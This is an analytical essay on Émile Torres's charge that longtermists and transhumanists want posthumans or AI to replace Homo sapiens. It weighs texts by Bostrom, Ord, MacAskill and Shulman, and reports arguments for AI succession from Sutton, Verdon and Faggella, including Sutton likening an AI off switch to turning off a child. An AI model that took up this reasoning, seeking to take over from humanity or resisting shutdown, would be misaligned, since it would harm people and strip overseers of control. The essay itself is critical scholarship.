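# Do longtermism and transhumanism covertly endorse replacing humanity with posthuman successors?

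## What exactly does Torres accuse these movements of?

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to move far beyond present human limits on lifespan, mind and body. Transhumanists use the word "posthuman" for a being whose capacities far exceed those of any present human. A posthuman might be a changed human, an uploaded mind (a copy of a human brain that runs on a computer) or a new AI.

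Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists reason that future people matter as much as people alive today, that there may be vastly more of them, and that present choices can affect their lives. Many longtermists belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. The rationalists are the community around LessWrong, a website that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better. Many rationalists worry about the danger of advanced AI.

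These groups share members, donors and ideas. The philosopher Émile P. Torres argues that they also share a goal most people would reject, a future in which Homo sapiens gives way to posthumans, most of them digital. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) says they belonged to these groups from 2009 to 2019 and held the worldview they now criticize. They also cite a 2023 survey that ranked them sixth by output among writers on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the future's potential. Torres therefore knows the texts and many of the people, but one former member's account of their own beliefs doesn't establish what the other members believe.

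### How the charge grew

In 2021 Torres published essays against longtermism. In one, quoted in the writer Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Torres predicts a global catastrophe if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate, and calls for slowing or halting innovation. In another passage that Brennan quotes, Torres objects that longtermists would consider the trillions of future people never born the worst thing about an AI catastrophe, and the deaths of 8 billion living people the second worst. Torres feared that anyone who believed this would neglect or harm living people for the sake of the far future. Neither passage mentions a new species replacing humanity.

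It does in an article for Salon two years later. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, replied that some of the signatories meant something unusual by "extinction", and distinguished three kinds:

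- Terminal extinction: Homo sapiens dies out forever.
- Final extinction: Homo sapiens dies out and leaves no successors.
- Normative extinction: humanity has successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

If genetic engineers produced a posthuman species over one or two generations and the remaining members of Homo sapiens then died out, the extinction would be terminal but not final. Torres says the movements would welcome it. If a badly designed AI instead killed everyone and made paperclips forever, the extinction would also be terminal but not final, because the AI would be a successor. But it would be normative too, because nothing the AI did would have any value. With these distinctions, Torres can explain how someone might campaign against extinction by AI and still not mind the end of Homo sapiens.

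Torres's claims vary in strength. In one place Torres says these movements would see the loss of Homo sapiens as "no great loss", and in another as "a cause for rejoicing", provided the right successors were there. The first claim describes indifference, and someone who would accept a world without Homo sapiens need not want anyone gone. Torres also concedes that posthumans might live alongside "legacy humans", though perhaps only as we live alongside sheep or dogs. Finally, Torres guesses that virtually everyone in these movements expects a digital next step, one that "probably" means casting Homo sapiens aside.

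By then Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru had named their target TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Brennan defines Extropians as people who think that humans should settle space and create or become many kinds of posthuman mind, and describes cosmism as nearly the same thing. Singularitarians, in Brennan's definition, expect humans to create a superhuman intelligence in the medium term.

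Gebru and Torres set out the concept at length in 2024, in a paper for the journal First Monday. People often cite it for the charge of replacement, but its main subject lies elsewhere. Gebru's research institute gives the thesis in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*: the values behind much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) come from the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century, and the eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread among those who are trying to build it. Anuja Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, goes through the argument under eight headings. Four concern what the seven movements have in common:

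- a line of descent from early eugenics through transhumanism
- beliefs about the ultimate fate of humanity, with utopia on one side and doom on the other
- discriminatory attitudes, including a fixation on IQ
- influence, much of it through billionaires

The other four concern harms from the race to build AGI. Developers build systems with no defined purpose, which nobody can test properly. They also use up resources, escape accountability, and borrow the language of safety.

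Gebru and Torres discuss posthumans mainly as part of their argument about eugenics. They regard the seven movements as a second wave of eugenics, which arose once genetic engineering made it conceivable to "improve" people within a single generation. They also describe the pursuit of AGI as a quest for a superior being "akin to a machine-god". Both points support the claim that the movements want beings better than humans, but the end of Homo sapiens is not one of the eight headings.

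Torres (2025) brought the two themes together in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, published in July. It starts from an interview in which a New York Times columnist asked the investor Peter Thiel whether the human race should survive. Thiel hesitated, said yes, and then wished for far more bodily transformation than medicine now offers. Torres comments that the old eugenicists wanted one group of humans to dominate the others, while transhumanists like Thiel apparently want a new species to rule. According to Torres, "digital eugenicists" go further and want to eliminate biology altogether. They might upload their own minds or build AIs that have no human origin.

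Torres thinks that even people who chose to be uploaded would not survive it. A computer can run two copies of an uploaded mind. If each copy were the original person, deleting one would make that person both alive and dead. Torres concludes that a self cannot be uploaded. If that is right, a society that uploads itself dies and leaves only copies, even if everyone took part willingly. Many philosophers dispute this view of personal identity, but Torres's broader charge does not depend on it.

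Torres states the accusation most exactly in newsletter posts from autumn 2026. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, October 6, 2026) describes a "two-step agenda" in Silicon Valley and separates people who accept both steps from people who accept only one. AI successionism is the view that AI is humanity's rightful heir, which Torres considers only one variety of pro-extinctionism. In the November post for journalists, Torres responds to AI companies' warning that a "misaligned" superintelligence, one with the wrong goals, would kill everyone. Torres argues that a superintelligence aligned with the TESCREAL worldview would "almost certainly" end our biological species too.

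### The charge, step by step

Put together from these writings, the charge runs as follows.

1. The movements want humans to create posthumans or to become posthuman. This is a claim about what people believe.
2. Many of their members want posthumans then to take the place of Homo sapiens. Torres calls this the replacement view. This too is a claim about belief.
3. Other members want posthumans to exist and ordinary humans to live on beside them. Torres calls this the coexistence view. It is again a claim about belief, and it concedes that a person can accept step 1 and reject step 2.
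4. Ordinary humans would die out anyway. Posthumans would run the world, and humans would be useless to them while using up resources that posthumans could put to other purposes. This is a prediction.

The difference matters because the two kinds of claim need different evidence. What people have written and said can confirm or refute a claim about their beliefs, but not the prediction, which might be true even if every transhumanist sincerely hoped for coexistence. In that case they would be mistaken about the consequences of their project, but "pro-extinctionist" would be a poor word for them. Torres defines a pro-extinctionist as someone who thinks it would be better if our species no longer existed, and a person can underestimate a danger without thinking that.

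Torres sometimes treats a forecast of where a person's views would lead as evidence of what that person wants. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written that AI might allow radical changes to human biology and, some day, uploaded minds. Torres lists Amodei among the pro-extinctionists, grants that he would "probably never publicly say" that our species should die out, and then asks the reader to consider what would happen to humans once posthumans were in charge. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) treats the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander similarly. Alexander had written that a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI would leave humanity in "permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Torres takes Alexander to be a pro-extinctionist, though other readers took the remark as a preference for a world that AIs run on humans' behalf.

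This is also where the suspicion of concealment comes from. The Salon article says that the 2023 statement "conceals a secret". Truthdig, a magazine that publishes Torres's essays, introduced one from October 2025 with the line that Yudkowsky and a co-author "hide their radical transhumanist agenda" behind concern about AI safety. Yet in the October 2026 post Torres says that most people in the movements hold the replacement view, some implicitly "but many explicitly". The accusation of secrecy can therefore apply only to people who have not stated the view, and their silence is not enough to support it, since people who do not hold the view are silent about it too.

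### Torres's own view of extinction

The word "pro-extinctionist" comes from a wider scheme. Torres (2025) applies it in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* to a superintelligence that kills everyone. The scheme rests on a distinction between Going Extinct, the process by which humanity disappears, and Being Extinct, the condition that follows, which is like the difference between dying and being dead. A person can fear the pain of dying but feel nothing about no longer existing, or can dread both.

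Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or cut lives short against people's will. People disagree about what Being Extinct adds. Torres plots the badness of a catastrophe against the number of deaths. The line rises as more people die, and the three positions diverge when deaths reach 100% of the population.

On an equivalence view, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early death that bring it about, and the absence of humans afterwards harms nobody.

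On a further-loss view, the line jumps at that point, because extinction also destroys everything that would have come later. The philosopher Derek Parfit made the idea famous by comparing peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He judged the difference between the two wars to be much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. The size of the jump depends on what one thinks the future would have held. Torres cites longtermist estimates that at least 10<sup>58</sup> digital people could exist in the reachable universe, a number that makes 8 billion deaths seem negligible by comparison. A further-loss theorist would also regret a peaceful extinction. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

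Pro-extinctionists hold that the deaths involved in human extinction would be terrible, but that a world without humans would be better than one with them. Most of them reject killing. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, wants humanity to die out only through people no longer having children.

This scheme classes longtermists and transhumanists as further-loss theorists, which seems to put them at the opposite end from the pro-extinctionists. Torres adds in a footnote that some of these views count as pro-extinctionist if "humanity" is defined narrowly. Much of the dispute depends on this definition, because a transhumanist who wants humanity to last as long as possible, counting our descendants of any kind, may be content to see Homo sapiens end.

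Torres identifies as an equivalence theorist "with some qualifications". They would see nothing bad in the end of humanity if everyone freely chose not to have children. Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone in the world not to procreate, so that the species dies out over 120 years. They write that equivalence theorists would presumably have no objection if the arguments were good and nobody was coerced.

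Torres says they are not a pro-extinctionist, and they describe extinction by catastrophe as "absolutely horrendous". Under the right conditions they would not mourn the end of our species, but on their definitions a pro-extinctionist must also think that human absence would be an improvement. They blur this distinction in the footnotes, where they admit some sympathy with all three arguments for pro-extinctionism that they discuss (that life is inherently bad, that it happens to be very bad, and that humans ruin the biosphere). They also admit sympathy with a further-loss view that they call "humanism".

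As an equivalence theorist, Torres cannot consistently object to a future without Homo sapiens in itself, only to a bad way of getting there. If every human being freely chose to become posthuman, or to be the last of their family line, the objection would no longer apply, apart from the worry about uploading and whatever weight Torres gives to humanism. Most of the charge's moral force therefore has to come from coercion and early death. Torres moves in this direction in the October post on war, arguing that almost none of the 8.3 billion people on Earth want digital beings to take over, and that a tiny community is making the choice for them.

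### Is there one ideology to accuse?

Brennan denies that the movements are a single group, which is how this report has treated them so far, but grants that the acronym describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will lead to deaths, yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will shape the future more than almost any other technology, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares this to American politics, where Republicans and Democrats disagree about nearly everything except that voters should choose the government.

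Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it, and assumes that anyone who holds one of the seven views holds the rest. Many effective altruists accept the arguments about dangerous AI but have no interest in transhumanism or settling space. The objection bears directly on step 1, since buying malaria nets or working to prevent engineered pandemics does not express a wish for posthumans.

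The bioethicist Murilo Vilaça (2026) makes the same point in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, arguing that it is a fallacy of composition to infer that a whole group holds a view because some members do. Vilaça also objects that the word "eugenics" discredits an opponent before any argument has begun. The grievance is partly personal, because Torres had applied "digital eugenics" to a paper Vilaça co-wrote on what kind of artificial successor might preserve some human value if extinction were already certain. Vilaça replies that the paper neither recommends extinction nor proposes to do away with biology. As Vilaça describes the paper, Torres's own definition of a digital eugenicist does not apply to it.

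In posts from October and November 2026, Torres argues that TESCREAL is best understood as a name for the dominant worldview of Silicon Valley that also records its origins and its development since the late 1980s. On this reading, the acronym's seven movements are linked by a shared history, so finding an effective altruist who dislikes transhumanism doesn't refute the label. Torres describes the worldview's central program as building superintelligence, creating or becoming posthumans, and filling the universe with them.

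The answer works, but it changes who is accused. In 2023 Torres defined a TESCREAList as anyone who accepts more than one of the seven ideologies. That definition includes longtermist effective altruists who have no wish for posthumans, and the charge is false of them. By October 2026 Torres defined a TESCREAList as "just someone who accepts this worldview". Step 1 is now true of every TESCREAList by definition, but being an effective altruist or liking LessWrong no longer shows that someone is one. Showing that requires evidence of what the person has written about posthumans and the future of Homo sapiens.

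## What do the quoted longtermist texts say about replacing humans?

Most of the quotations in this dispute come from four Oxford philosophers: Nick Bostrom, whose early papers defined existential risk; Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice* (2020); and Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who wrote *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They use "human" and "extinction" more broadly than most people do, so the meaning of the quotations depends largely on how they define these words.

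### Who counts as human?

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as a threat that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and severely damage its potential. The first half of this definition doesn't specify a species. An uploaded mind would be intelligent and come from Earth, so Earth-originating intelligent life could outlast Homo sapiens.

The second half allows for an existential disaster in which nobody dies. Bostrom calls one such disaster a "crunch", in which human life goes on but something permanently prevents humankind from developing into posthumanity. If ordinary humans lived contentedly for a million years but could never become anything else, that would be a crunch. This is good evidence for the first step of Torres's charge, at least for Bostrom in 2002. It doesn't support the second step, that posthumans should then take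 humanity's place, because fearing that posthumans might never arrive implies nothing about whether humans should go once they do.

The first half of the definition also seems to cover hostile AIs. In a LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as the Most Important Task for Humanity*, a commenter pointed out that they are Earth-originating and intelligent too, though perhaps not "life". Bostrom clearly didn't intend to count them as survivors, since the 2002 paper lists a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways for Earth-originating intelligent life to die out. In his example, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Taken literally, the definition conflicts with this example. An obvious repair is to require that a successor be the kind of being whose life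 matters.

Greaves and MacAskill include such a requirement. In the passage that Torres quotes, they use "human" to mean both Homo sapiens and "whatever descendants with at least comparable moral status we may have", even if those descendants belong to another species or are not biological. A being has moral status if its interests matter in their own right. A conscious AI might meet this requirement, but the calculating device presumably would not.

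Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, meaning the range of futures still open to us. The definition alone doesn't specify who belongs to humanity. But the test is now whether people can still choose among good futures, rather than whether they reach a particular one.

### Four futures

The definitions lead to different conclusions when applied to particular cases. The table shows whether humanity goes extinct in each of four futures under each definition or, under Ord's, whether it loses its potential.

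| Future | Homo sapiens only | Bostrom | Greaves and MacAskill | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies and nothing follows | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People freely change or upload themselves until no Homo sapiens remain | Yes | No | No, if the successors have comparable moral status | Probably not |
| Humans and digital minds live side by side | No | No | No | No |
| A conscious AI kills everyone and flourishes | Yes | No, read literally | No, if the AI is a descendant with comparable moral status | Depends on whether the AI is part of "humanity" |

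In the second future Homo sapiens no longer exists, but this need not count as a loss under any of the broad definitions. A longtermist could still call the outcome a catastrophe if the uploads turned out not to be conscious, or if the new civilization gradually lost everything people now value. If the change was freely chosen and the successors thrived, a longtermist would have little to object to. Torres, who sees nothing bad in an extinction that everyone freely chooses, would have little to object to either.

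The fourth future is the disturbing one, because every living person is murdered and the definition still doesn't count this as "human extinction", which is far from the ordinary meaning of the phrase. Torres accepts that longtermists could still call it a horrible catastrophe, because more than 8 billion people would die, and compares it to genocide rather than to the killing of all humanity. Longtermists can also object to the killing itself. Bramble, a philosopher who rejects longtermism, notes in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism* (2023) that MacAskill denies that the ends always justify the means and accepts constraints against violating people's rights. MacAskill also thinks we have special reasons to give extra weight to the interests of people alive now. Someone with those beliefs can condemn the AI's takeover however happy the AI becomes.

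Torres concludes that agreement on avoiding human extinction may be "merely superficial". One person might want Homo sapiens to survive, while another might accept the broad definition and work to create a posthuman species that supplants us, which the first would find repugnant. The argument is sound, and it gives us good reason to ask anyone who campaigns against extinction what they want to save. But it shows only that a longtermist could want replacement without contradicting themselves. Someone can count posthuman descendants as part of humanity without wanting them to replace Homo sapiens.

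In a note to the 2025 paper, Torres writes that because of these definitions "one might wish to classify" versions of transhumanism and longtermism as pro-extinctionist. In posts from autumn 2026, Torres drops the hedge and attributes the replacement view to most people in the movements. The broad definitions can't support that stronger claim, because they specify only what counts as survival. To show that someone would prefer a world without Homo sapiens, Torres needs evidence about what that person thinks makes a future good.

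### Counting the people who could exist

Bramble argues that longtermism rests on the idea that each new happy being makes the world better in itself. Suppose an asteroid will destroy Earth in 200 years unless we act. Longtermists would want to spend heavily on stopping it so that later generations could exist. If they cared only about helping the people who will exist later, the asteroid would give them less to do, because there would be fewer people to help. MacAskill writes that if future people are well enough off, a civilization twice as large is twice as good.

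Total utilitarianism is the purest version of this idea. It ranks outcomes by their total wellbeing, whoever has it. The theory gives Homo sapiens no special standing, and Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated how much wellbeing might be at stake if humanity delays settling space. The calculation covers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own:

1. The supercluster contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars.
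2. A planet-sized computer drawing on one star could perform about 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second, which gives 10<sup>55</sup> for all the stars together.
3. A human brain performs roughly 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, and simulating its surroundings adds little.
4. Dividing the total by the needs of one brain gives 10<sup>38</sup> simulated people at a time, or about 10<sup>38</sup> lives per century.

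Each century of delay therefore prevents about 10<sup>38</sup> possible lives, or about 10<sup>29</sup> every second. Bostrom then repeats the estimate without computers, assuming that each star supports 10<sup>10</sup> biological humans. The supercluster would then hold 10<sup>23</sup> people, and each second of delay would still prevent more than ten trillion possible lives.

Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian should care far more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could cause would last for years or decades. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

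The estimate of 10<sup>58</sup> digital people, which Torres attributes to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is larger because it covers everything our descendants could ever reach, not one supercluster for one century. It is the number of lives the available resources could support if civilization spread that far and used them for this purpose. Longtermist arguments don't require a number this large. Torres also cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion future people, all of them biological, which assumes that humans stay on Earth for another 10 million years with a constant population and 100-year lifespans.

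*Astronomical Waste* doesn't recommend replacing anyone. Bostrom calls the simulated people "human lives" and reaches the same conclusion from the biological estimate. Still, the argument gives Torres some support. The digital estimate is 10<sup>15</sup> times the biological one, so anyone who wants the largest possible total has an overwhelming reason to prefer digital people wherever the two compete for resources.

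The other feature appears in Bostrom's discussion of "person-affecting" utilitarians, who care about people who exist or will exist anyway and see no loss in possible people never being born. Bostrom writes that for them "it is crucial that extant people be saved", so it isn't enough that humankind survives to settle space. This implies that for a total utilitarian the survival of present people is not crucial in the same way. Their deaths would count as a loss, but a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh it.

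Bramble rejects the premise behind all these calculations, that every new happy being makes the world better. Bramble imagines a wand that could create trillions of happy beings in a part of the universe so remote that nobody will ever meet them. If the premise were true, not using the wand would be a terrible failure, yet to Bramble it doesn't seem bad at all. Longtermists can answer that this intuition is weaker than the conviction that human extinction would be a disaster even if it harmed nobody. Bramble thinks such an extinction would be deeply sad, and that people mistake its sadness for badness. On Bramble's view, the figure of 10<sup>58</sup> is no reason to create digital people, let alone to make room for them.

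### Sharing resources with digital minds

*Astronomical Waste* leaves open what should happen if digital minds and humans want the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) address that question in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They introduce the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. The philosopher Robert Nozick had imagined such a being, the "utility monster", to object that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone else to it.

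Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. Software is easy to copy, so a few minds could quickly become billions. A digital mind may also need little energy. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Faster hardware could fit thousands of years of experience into a calendar year. Designers could also leave out boredom and the other evolved mechanisms that limit human pleasure. The remaining ways depend more on what one thinks wellbeing is. For example, if wellbeing consists of satisfied desires, a designer could build minds whose desires are very easy to satisfy.

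Shulman and Bostrom conclude from this, in the paper's most damaging sentence, that if super-beneficiaries already exist, we ought to give them everything and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful". They present this as the result "from a simple utilitarian perspective" and point out in the next paragraph that many ethical theories reject it, so anyone who quotes the sentence as their recommendation misrepresents them. But they take simple utilitarianism seriously and correctly describe what it implies, and a reader who accepts the theory without qualification has to accept the result.

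Humans could lose out to digital minds even in a society that rejects utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a state that pays everyone a basic income. If digital minds qualify and multiply quickly, equal payments would have to fall below what a human needs to stay alive. Equal votes would likewise put digital minds in control of taxes and property rights. Humans lose out in this scenario because society applies fair-sounding rules to beings that reproduce very fast, not because anyone wants humans gone. This supports Torres's prediction that humans would fare badly among posthumans, but not the claim that longtermists hope they will.

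Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide the world's resources:

- Humans get 100%.
- Super-beneficiaries get 100%.
- Super-beneficiaries get 99.99%, and humans get 0.01%.

They estimate that, for a total utilitarian, the third division is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human point of view, it might be at least 90% as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich that 0.01% would be a fortune by present standards. They therefore favor the third division and conclude that a future with super-beneficiaries and a "greatly flourishing human population" could do very well from both points of view. They also suggest designing digital minds that would want to protect humans' rights and privileges.

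The paper explicitly endorses coexistence, so it is poor evidence for the replacement view. Its reasons are less comforting. Shulman and Bostrom defend the human share as a wise compromise among people who are unsure which moral theory is right and want to avoid conflict, "whether or not it is optimal at the level of fundamental moral theory". They liken it to protecting minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

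A strict total utilitarian who was sure of the theory and of winning would have no reason to compromise. By the figures in *Astronomical Waste*, 0.01% of the supercluster could support 10<sup>34</sup> digital lives per century, and a strict maximizer would not give up that many for the sake of the humans who would use those resources instead. Doubt about total utilitarianism, or the need to bargain, is what protects humans here. Shulman and Bostrom also admit that the arrangement is easier to describe than to keep stable once digital minds outnumber and outpace us.

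### Has Torres quoted fairly?

Longtermists who replied to Torres's 2021 essays complained that Torres had cut quotations short. One essay quoted Bostrom as writing that "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk, but the sentence in *Astronomical Waste* opens with "For standard utilitarians". The complaint is fair, because Bostrom was working out what a theory implies, and the shortened quotation presents that implication as his own advice.

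But the missing words matter less than the replies suggest. Bostrom argues in the same paper that some people who aren't utilitarians should also strongly oppose the waste, and that some mixed ethical views lead to a similar conclusion. With or without its opening words, the sentence is about preventing disasters, so it isn't evidence that Bostrom wants humans replaced.

Torres took the title of a short book against longtermism from *Existential Risks*, where Bostrom writes that even the worst catastrophes so far, including the world wars and the Black Death, are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Bostrom calls them tragic for the people affected, and says elsewhere in the paper that a disaster humanity can recover from may still be very serious. The quotation is still fair, because Bostrom does judge those events by their effect on the whole of history and finds it slight.

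Torres quoted a similar line from a later paper, in which Bostrom describes a recoverable collapse as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Read in context, this line is weaker evidence than the earlier one, because in the next sentence Bostrom suggests that perhaps we should view both such a collapse and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes".

Torres's oldest complaint, that longtermists mourn the unborn more than the dead, is better supported. Torres quotes the philosophers Peter Singer and Nick Beckstead and their co-author Matt Wage, who wrote in 2013 that billions of painful deaths would be "by far, not the worst thing about human extinction". The worst thing, they wrote, would be the absence of future generations. The surrounding text doesn't soften this claim. But in the continuation, which Bramble quotes, they hoped for generations of "human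 beings living rich and fulfilling lives". The passage shows how little weight present deaths can have in longtermist reasoning, but not a wish to replace humans with another species.

In *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (2021), Haydn Belfield accepts that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", and that Bostrom does regard a posthuman, spacefaring future as ethically desirable. But Belfield argues that longtermists have since restated their view so that it no longer depends on those commitments. Ord, for instance, proposes a "Long Reflection", a period for humanity to decide what to do with its potential. Its supporters propose holding off on transhumanist enhancement and large-scale space settlement until it is over. If people then chose never to become posthuman and never to leave Earth, Belfield writes, longtermists would "not necessarily" think that humanity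 had destroyed its potential.

This answers the first step of the charge for longtermists who accept the restatement, because a person can want humanity to keep its options open without wanting posthumans. The restatement doesn't fit Ord's own writing perfectly, since Ord also warns against "forever preserving humanity as it is now". But that warning is about making the choice permanent, and a people who decided to stay human could later change their minds.

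The newer longtermism has changed its position on replacement less than Belfield suggests. Greaves and MacAskill, whom Belfield names among the reformers, extended "human" to include non-biological descendants. Nothing in Belfield's account rules out that a Long Reflection could end with a decision to let Homo sapiens disappear. The reform adds a requirement that humanity make the decision together, which would exclude a takeover by a few AI companies as firmly as Torres does.

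## Who openly wants AI to succeed humanity, and how do rationalists answer?

AI successionists tell humanity to make way for machines, or at least not to mind doing so. None of the longtermists quoted so far says this. Some successionists would be glad to see humanity bow out, some accept extinction as a risk worth taking, and some mainly expect humans to lose control.

### From mind children to effective accelerationism

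The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children", a phrase he used as the title of a 1988 book. In a later passage, which Jan Kulveit quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Moravec says he is less alarmed than others by such machines because they will be "ourselves in more potent form". He adds that we should give them every advantage and, after a comfortable retirement, bow out when we have nothing left to contribute. Moravec thus welcomes a slow and gentle end to humanity, in which machines succeed us as children succeed their parents.

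In *The Artilect War* (2005), Hugo de Garis, who worked on artificial brains, predicts machines of godlike intellect, which he calls artilects, and a political split over whether to build them. "Cosmists" think building them is humanity's destiny, while "Terrans" want to forbid it because artilects might exterminate us. De Garis expects the two sides to fight a war that kills billions. He sides with the Cosmists, with misgivings, so he accepts the risk of extinction but doesn't hope for it.

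We know the views of Google co-founder Larry Page only through other people. Elon Musk retold one story about him in a December 2026 interview, which 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) gives in Chinese translation. By his account, Musk said at his 2015 birthday party that humans must still exist in the future, not just machine consciousness, and Page called him a "speciesist" for favoring humans. Musk has a stake in the story, since he gives it as his reason for founding OpenAI. But the physicist Max Tegmark was also recalling the party when, according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, he said Page had described digital life as "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Neither account has Page saying that humans should die, though if Musk's account is accurate, Page didn't think anyone had to make sure they lived.

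The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award in 2025, has defended succession in public and in detail. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that September, Sutton argued that it is inevitable:

1. No government or organization speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
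3. They won't stop at the human level, so superintelligence will follow.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

The conclusion is a prediction about "augmented humans" as well as AIs, and it is separate from Sutton's enthusiasm. He ranks the arrival of designed minds among the four great stages of the universe, and says we can choose whether to be proud of them as our offspring or horrified by them as strangers. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a 2026 talk, he urges people to embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

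Patel accepted all four steps but didn't find them comforting. He pointed out that Nazis were human, yet we would still worry about handing power to a generation of them. He suggested giving AIs sound values, as parents try to do with children. Sutton asked whether everyone could agree on any values, but added that change should be voluntary. That condition is hard to reconcile with his first step, because if nobody can speak for humanity, nobody can consent on its behalf.

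A Wall Street Journal writer asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity. In the excerpt in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he answered that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". He also compared an off switch for AI to a button for turning off a child who does the wrong thing. Sutton predicts a loss of control, urges us to celebrate it, and seems prepared to accept extinction as one possible outcome.

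Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posts as Beff Jezos. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, he argues from thermodynamics that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture free energy and turn it into entropy. Living things do this well, intelligence helps them do it better, and he considers capitalism a form of intelligence. He concludes that the universe favors larger and smarter civilizations, and he wants to help bring them about. Most free energy lies beyond Earth, and he thinks consciousness will have to become non-biological to reach the stars. He professes "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and thinks transhumanists are too attached to the human form. *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), by Scott Alexander, quotes at second hand an e/acc website that disclaims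 any affinity even for "the human mind structure".

This is indifference rather than a wish for extinction. Someone who doesn't care what minds are made of could be happy for some of them to stay biological. But the argument gives no reason to protect humans if they turn out to be inefficient. It also doesn't justify the step from what the universe favors to what people should want. One reader replied to Verdon with the case of a doctor who won't treat a cancer patient, on the grounds that the will of the universe is for the patient's body to nourish younger living things.

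Sigal Samuel, in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), lists powerful people who have shown sympathy for e/acc. Marc Andreessen named its thinkers among his "patron saints". Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. This is weak evidence that either of them is a successionist. Much of Verdon's text argues for free markets and against regulating AI, and an investor could like that part without having a view on humanity's fate. Andreessen also writes in his own manifesto that we will always be "the masters of technology", which is hard to reconcile with handing the world over to it.

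### Faggella's worthy successor

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, doesn't think that any powerful AI will do. A "worthy successor" would be so capable and so morally valuable that we should prefer it, rather than humanity, to decide the future of life. Faggella asks that it be conscious, and that it keep developing new powers and new kinds of value. Samuel heard him make the case at a symposium he organized in New York in September 2025. It runs roughly as follows:

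1. Perhaps nothing in the universe is rarer or more valuable than consciousness, by which Faggella means the ability to have experiences and give rise to moral value. He compares it to a flame.
2. Humanity is the torch that carries the flame at present, and may not be the best one.
3. An AI might carry the flame much further, and might have joys and forms of value that we can't imagine.
4. It would be parochial to tie our moral hopes forever to "23 chromosomes".
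5. If such an AI is possible, we should let it take over from us.

The argument supports handing over only to an AI for which step 3 is true, and that may not be the first one built. It also needs a further premise to justify replacing humans, since they could live alongside the AI. Humans would have to go only if they got in the way or used resources that the AI could turn into something better. A strict total utilitarian might say they did. Shulman and Bostrom's proposed compromise would leave humans a tiny share of the world's resources, which would remove most of that conflict while taking very little from the AI.

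Samuel makes a more basic objection. She argues that things are valuable only to someone, not from some cosmic vantage point, and that "we're valuable to us". Faggella could reply that a conscious AI's life would be valuable to the AI. That would be a reason to treat the AI well, but it falls far short of a duty to give up our own place for it. Faggella would welcome a handover to the right AI and accept human extinction as part of it. In a post that Kulveit quotes, he calls "dumb apes forever" a bad ending for life on Earth.

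Faggella held the invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences, and Samuel had to agree to name only the keynote speakers. The attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape US policy on AI. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella called him brave and told him most of the room disagreed.

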